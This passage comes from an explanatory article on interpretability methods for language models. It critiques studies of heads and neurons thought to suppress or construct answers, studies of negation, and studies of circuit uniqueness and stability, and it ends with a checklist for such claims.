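| the fact ("Apple") | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| the false statement ("Google") | 2,171 | 175 |
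| something else | 0 | 1,403 |

The model gave 1,996 fewer copied answers but only 593 more factual ones, and the remaining 1,403 prompts ended in a third word. This is what one would expect if the heads suppress "Google" without promoting "Apple". Factual answers rose from 49.8% to 94.0% of the copied and factual answers combined, but that percentage alone would look like much better recall because it leaves out the third words.

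Other findings did not hold as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the main head that favours the false statement, or strengthening two that favour the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The word before the colon also mattered. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 Small chose the fact on 50% of prompts that began with "Validate" and 31% of those that began with "Review".

The results also depended on the prompt's subject area. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts concerned vehicles or computers, and most of those had the answer in the product's name, as in "Honda Aviator". Strengthening the heads made the model favor the fact more often than the false statement in only three subject areas, including these two. Dotsinski and colleagues argue that such names partly explain the original finding that the model stores the fact at the words for the subject.

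### One score, two possible meanings

Al Mofael and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tested whether a set of heads in GPT-2 Small handles negation. They measured the model's behaviour with one number, the Negation Effect Score:

score = log P(target after the affirmative prefix) − log P(target after the negated prefix)

Suppose, hypothetically, that "jump" has a probability of 0.10 after "A frog can" and 0.02 after "A frog cannot". The score is log(0.10/0.02) = 1.61. The researchers count a positive score as a failure, because the model favours the affirmative continuation, and a negative score as a success.

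This convention is hard to accept if the target is the word that fits the affirmative sentence, since "cannot" ought to make "jump" less probable. On sentences about capitals, every pair had a positive score, which the researchers report as a failure rate of 100%. The average score was 2.04, which means that the negation typically cut the target's probability to about an eighth.

Zeroing the selected heads in the negated run raised the score on held-out sentences about abilities. Next, the researchers inserted the heads' outputs from the affirmative run, a step they call rescue, and the score rose further. On xNot360, an outside set of 360 sentence pairs, zeroing the heads had the opposite effect:

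| Intervention on xNot360 | Mean score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.762 |
| selected heads set to zero | 0.755 |
| outputs from the affirmative run inserted | 0.764 |

A difference of 0.007 changes the ratio of the two probabilities by 0.7%, so the reversal could easily be noise. The interventions affect only the negated run, so the score can rise only if the target becomes less probable there. Zeroing the heads therefore made "jump" less probable after "cannot" on the researchers' own sentences but, if the reversal is real, made the target slightly more probable on xNot360.

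Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that the heads push the model towards affirmative statements in the researchers' templates, so removing them makes it follow the negation better, while in natural text the heads strengthen the negation word. This explanation matches the changes in probability but contradicts the researchers' own convention, under which removing the heads weakened the model's response to negation in the templates and strengthened it on xNot360. It also doesn't explain the rescue, because the heads' outputs from "A frog can" should make "jump" more probable after "A frog cannot", but they made it even less probable.

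The comparison with random heads suggests that the selected heads affect these predictions in the templates, but the score can't show whether they promote the affirmative word, suppress it or carry the negation. Separate log-probabilities for the target and a suitable alternative would have narrowed the possibilities.

### Does the component carry the concept?

Random components are also a weak control. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for ten multiple-choice questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also held on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these results show that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

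Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, and the lead barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model relies on, not information about Paris. The heads in the GPT-2 negation study could also carry a constant signal. The researchers zeroed them and compared them with random heads, which doesn't rule this out. A better control for "not a gas" would insert the output from another negated prompt, such as "not in Asia". If the model still rejected "helium", the component would carry at most a general negation signal.

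In a second experiment, Yavuz measured both sides of a change of answer. The questions required two steps, for example from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from there to Scar. Copying 12 neurons' activations from the question about the first step usually made the model answer "Simba". For comparison, Yavuz zeroed another selected group. Across three models, the median changes were:

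| Intervention | Logit of the intermediate entity ("Simba") | Logit of the right answer ("Scar") |
|---|---|---|
| activations copied from the first-step question | +4.1 | −3.7 |
| other group set to zero | +2.7 | −5.4 |

Copying the neurons' activations worked about equally by promoting one answer and lowering the other, while zeroing them worked mainly by lowering the right answer. The copying result doesn't show that the neurons represent Simba in particular, because inserting their activations from an unrelated two-step question removed a median of 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the right answer.

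Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. For some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the model's preference. This happened for 3 of the 10 questions where the whole group reversed the preference in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. The samples are small, and Yavuz identified the separate subsets from logits without checking what the model wrote, but the results suggest that finding one group that changes the answer doesn't rule out another.

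### Can several circuits explain the same behaviour?

A circuit is a set of components and connections that reproduces a behaviour of the whole model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests identify only one circuit and one interpretation of it. They trained a tiny network on the XOR function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and enumerated the possible circuits and interpretations. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly, each with about 536 consistent interpretations on average.

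XOR illustrates the choice between suppression and construction. The formula "A or B, but not both" starts with a broad set of cases and removes some, while "A without B, or B without A" first builds the two specific combinations. Both formulas give the same outputs. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for XOR by intervening on the network's internal states, and both passed perfectly.

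The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, since they have to do many things with the same components. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects this ambiguity to disappear in larger models has to show why it would.

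In practice, researchers can't enumerate the circuits of a language model, so they estimate which connections matter from a sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the resulting circuits vary in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits with ten connections each, five of them shared, would score 5/15 = 0.33.

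Resampling the prompts produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.561, and paraphrasing them gave 0.799. Changes in method could reduce the overlap much more. On one task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two choices of settings produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.086, although one circuit disagreed with the full model on 19% of prompts and the other on 20%. A researcher would have no reason to prefer either circuit based on that error rate alone.

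Part of the variation comes from errors in gradient estimates such as attribution patching. But exact patching in GPT-2 Small also gave effects that varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. More prompts or better estimates might reduce this instability. The researchers distinguish it from the problem in the XOR network, where the explanations would fit equally well no matter how much data was collected.

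In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence that circuits with different connections can implement the same mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and swapping internal representations between the two kinds of word had little effect. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the performance.

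Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests distinguished the two. Different circuits can therefore represent the same mechanism. This addresses the worry about varying circuits better than the worry about XOR, where several algorithms fit a single network.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour and allow researchers to control it. If two explanations do this equally well, it may not matter which is true. That is reasonable when both predict the same result for every possible intervention. Suppression and construction predict the same answer to "not a gas", but they can predict different results when a researcher removes only the part that promotes "solid". Researchers can then test which mechanism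 is at work in that part of the model, even if many different circuits could produce the vector.

### A checklist for claims about suppression or construction

- Use matched controls. Compare "not" with "indeed", and replace an activation with its value from a negated prompt about another concept, as well as testing random components from the same layers.
- Choose heads, layers and scaling factors on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. The second set should include new subjects and new wordings, since both changed the results in GPT-2 Small.
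- Give effect sizes for both mechanisms. Report how far the right answer rises and how far the wrong one falls, each relative to the same unrelated words. Counting how many prompts show promoted or demoted words can't replace this.
- Repeat the test in a second model. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found a sparse-autoencoder latent in Gemma-3-4B that responds to negation words, one in Llama-3.1-8B that responds to the words in a negated context, and one in Qwen3.5-9B that responds to both.
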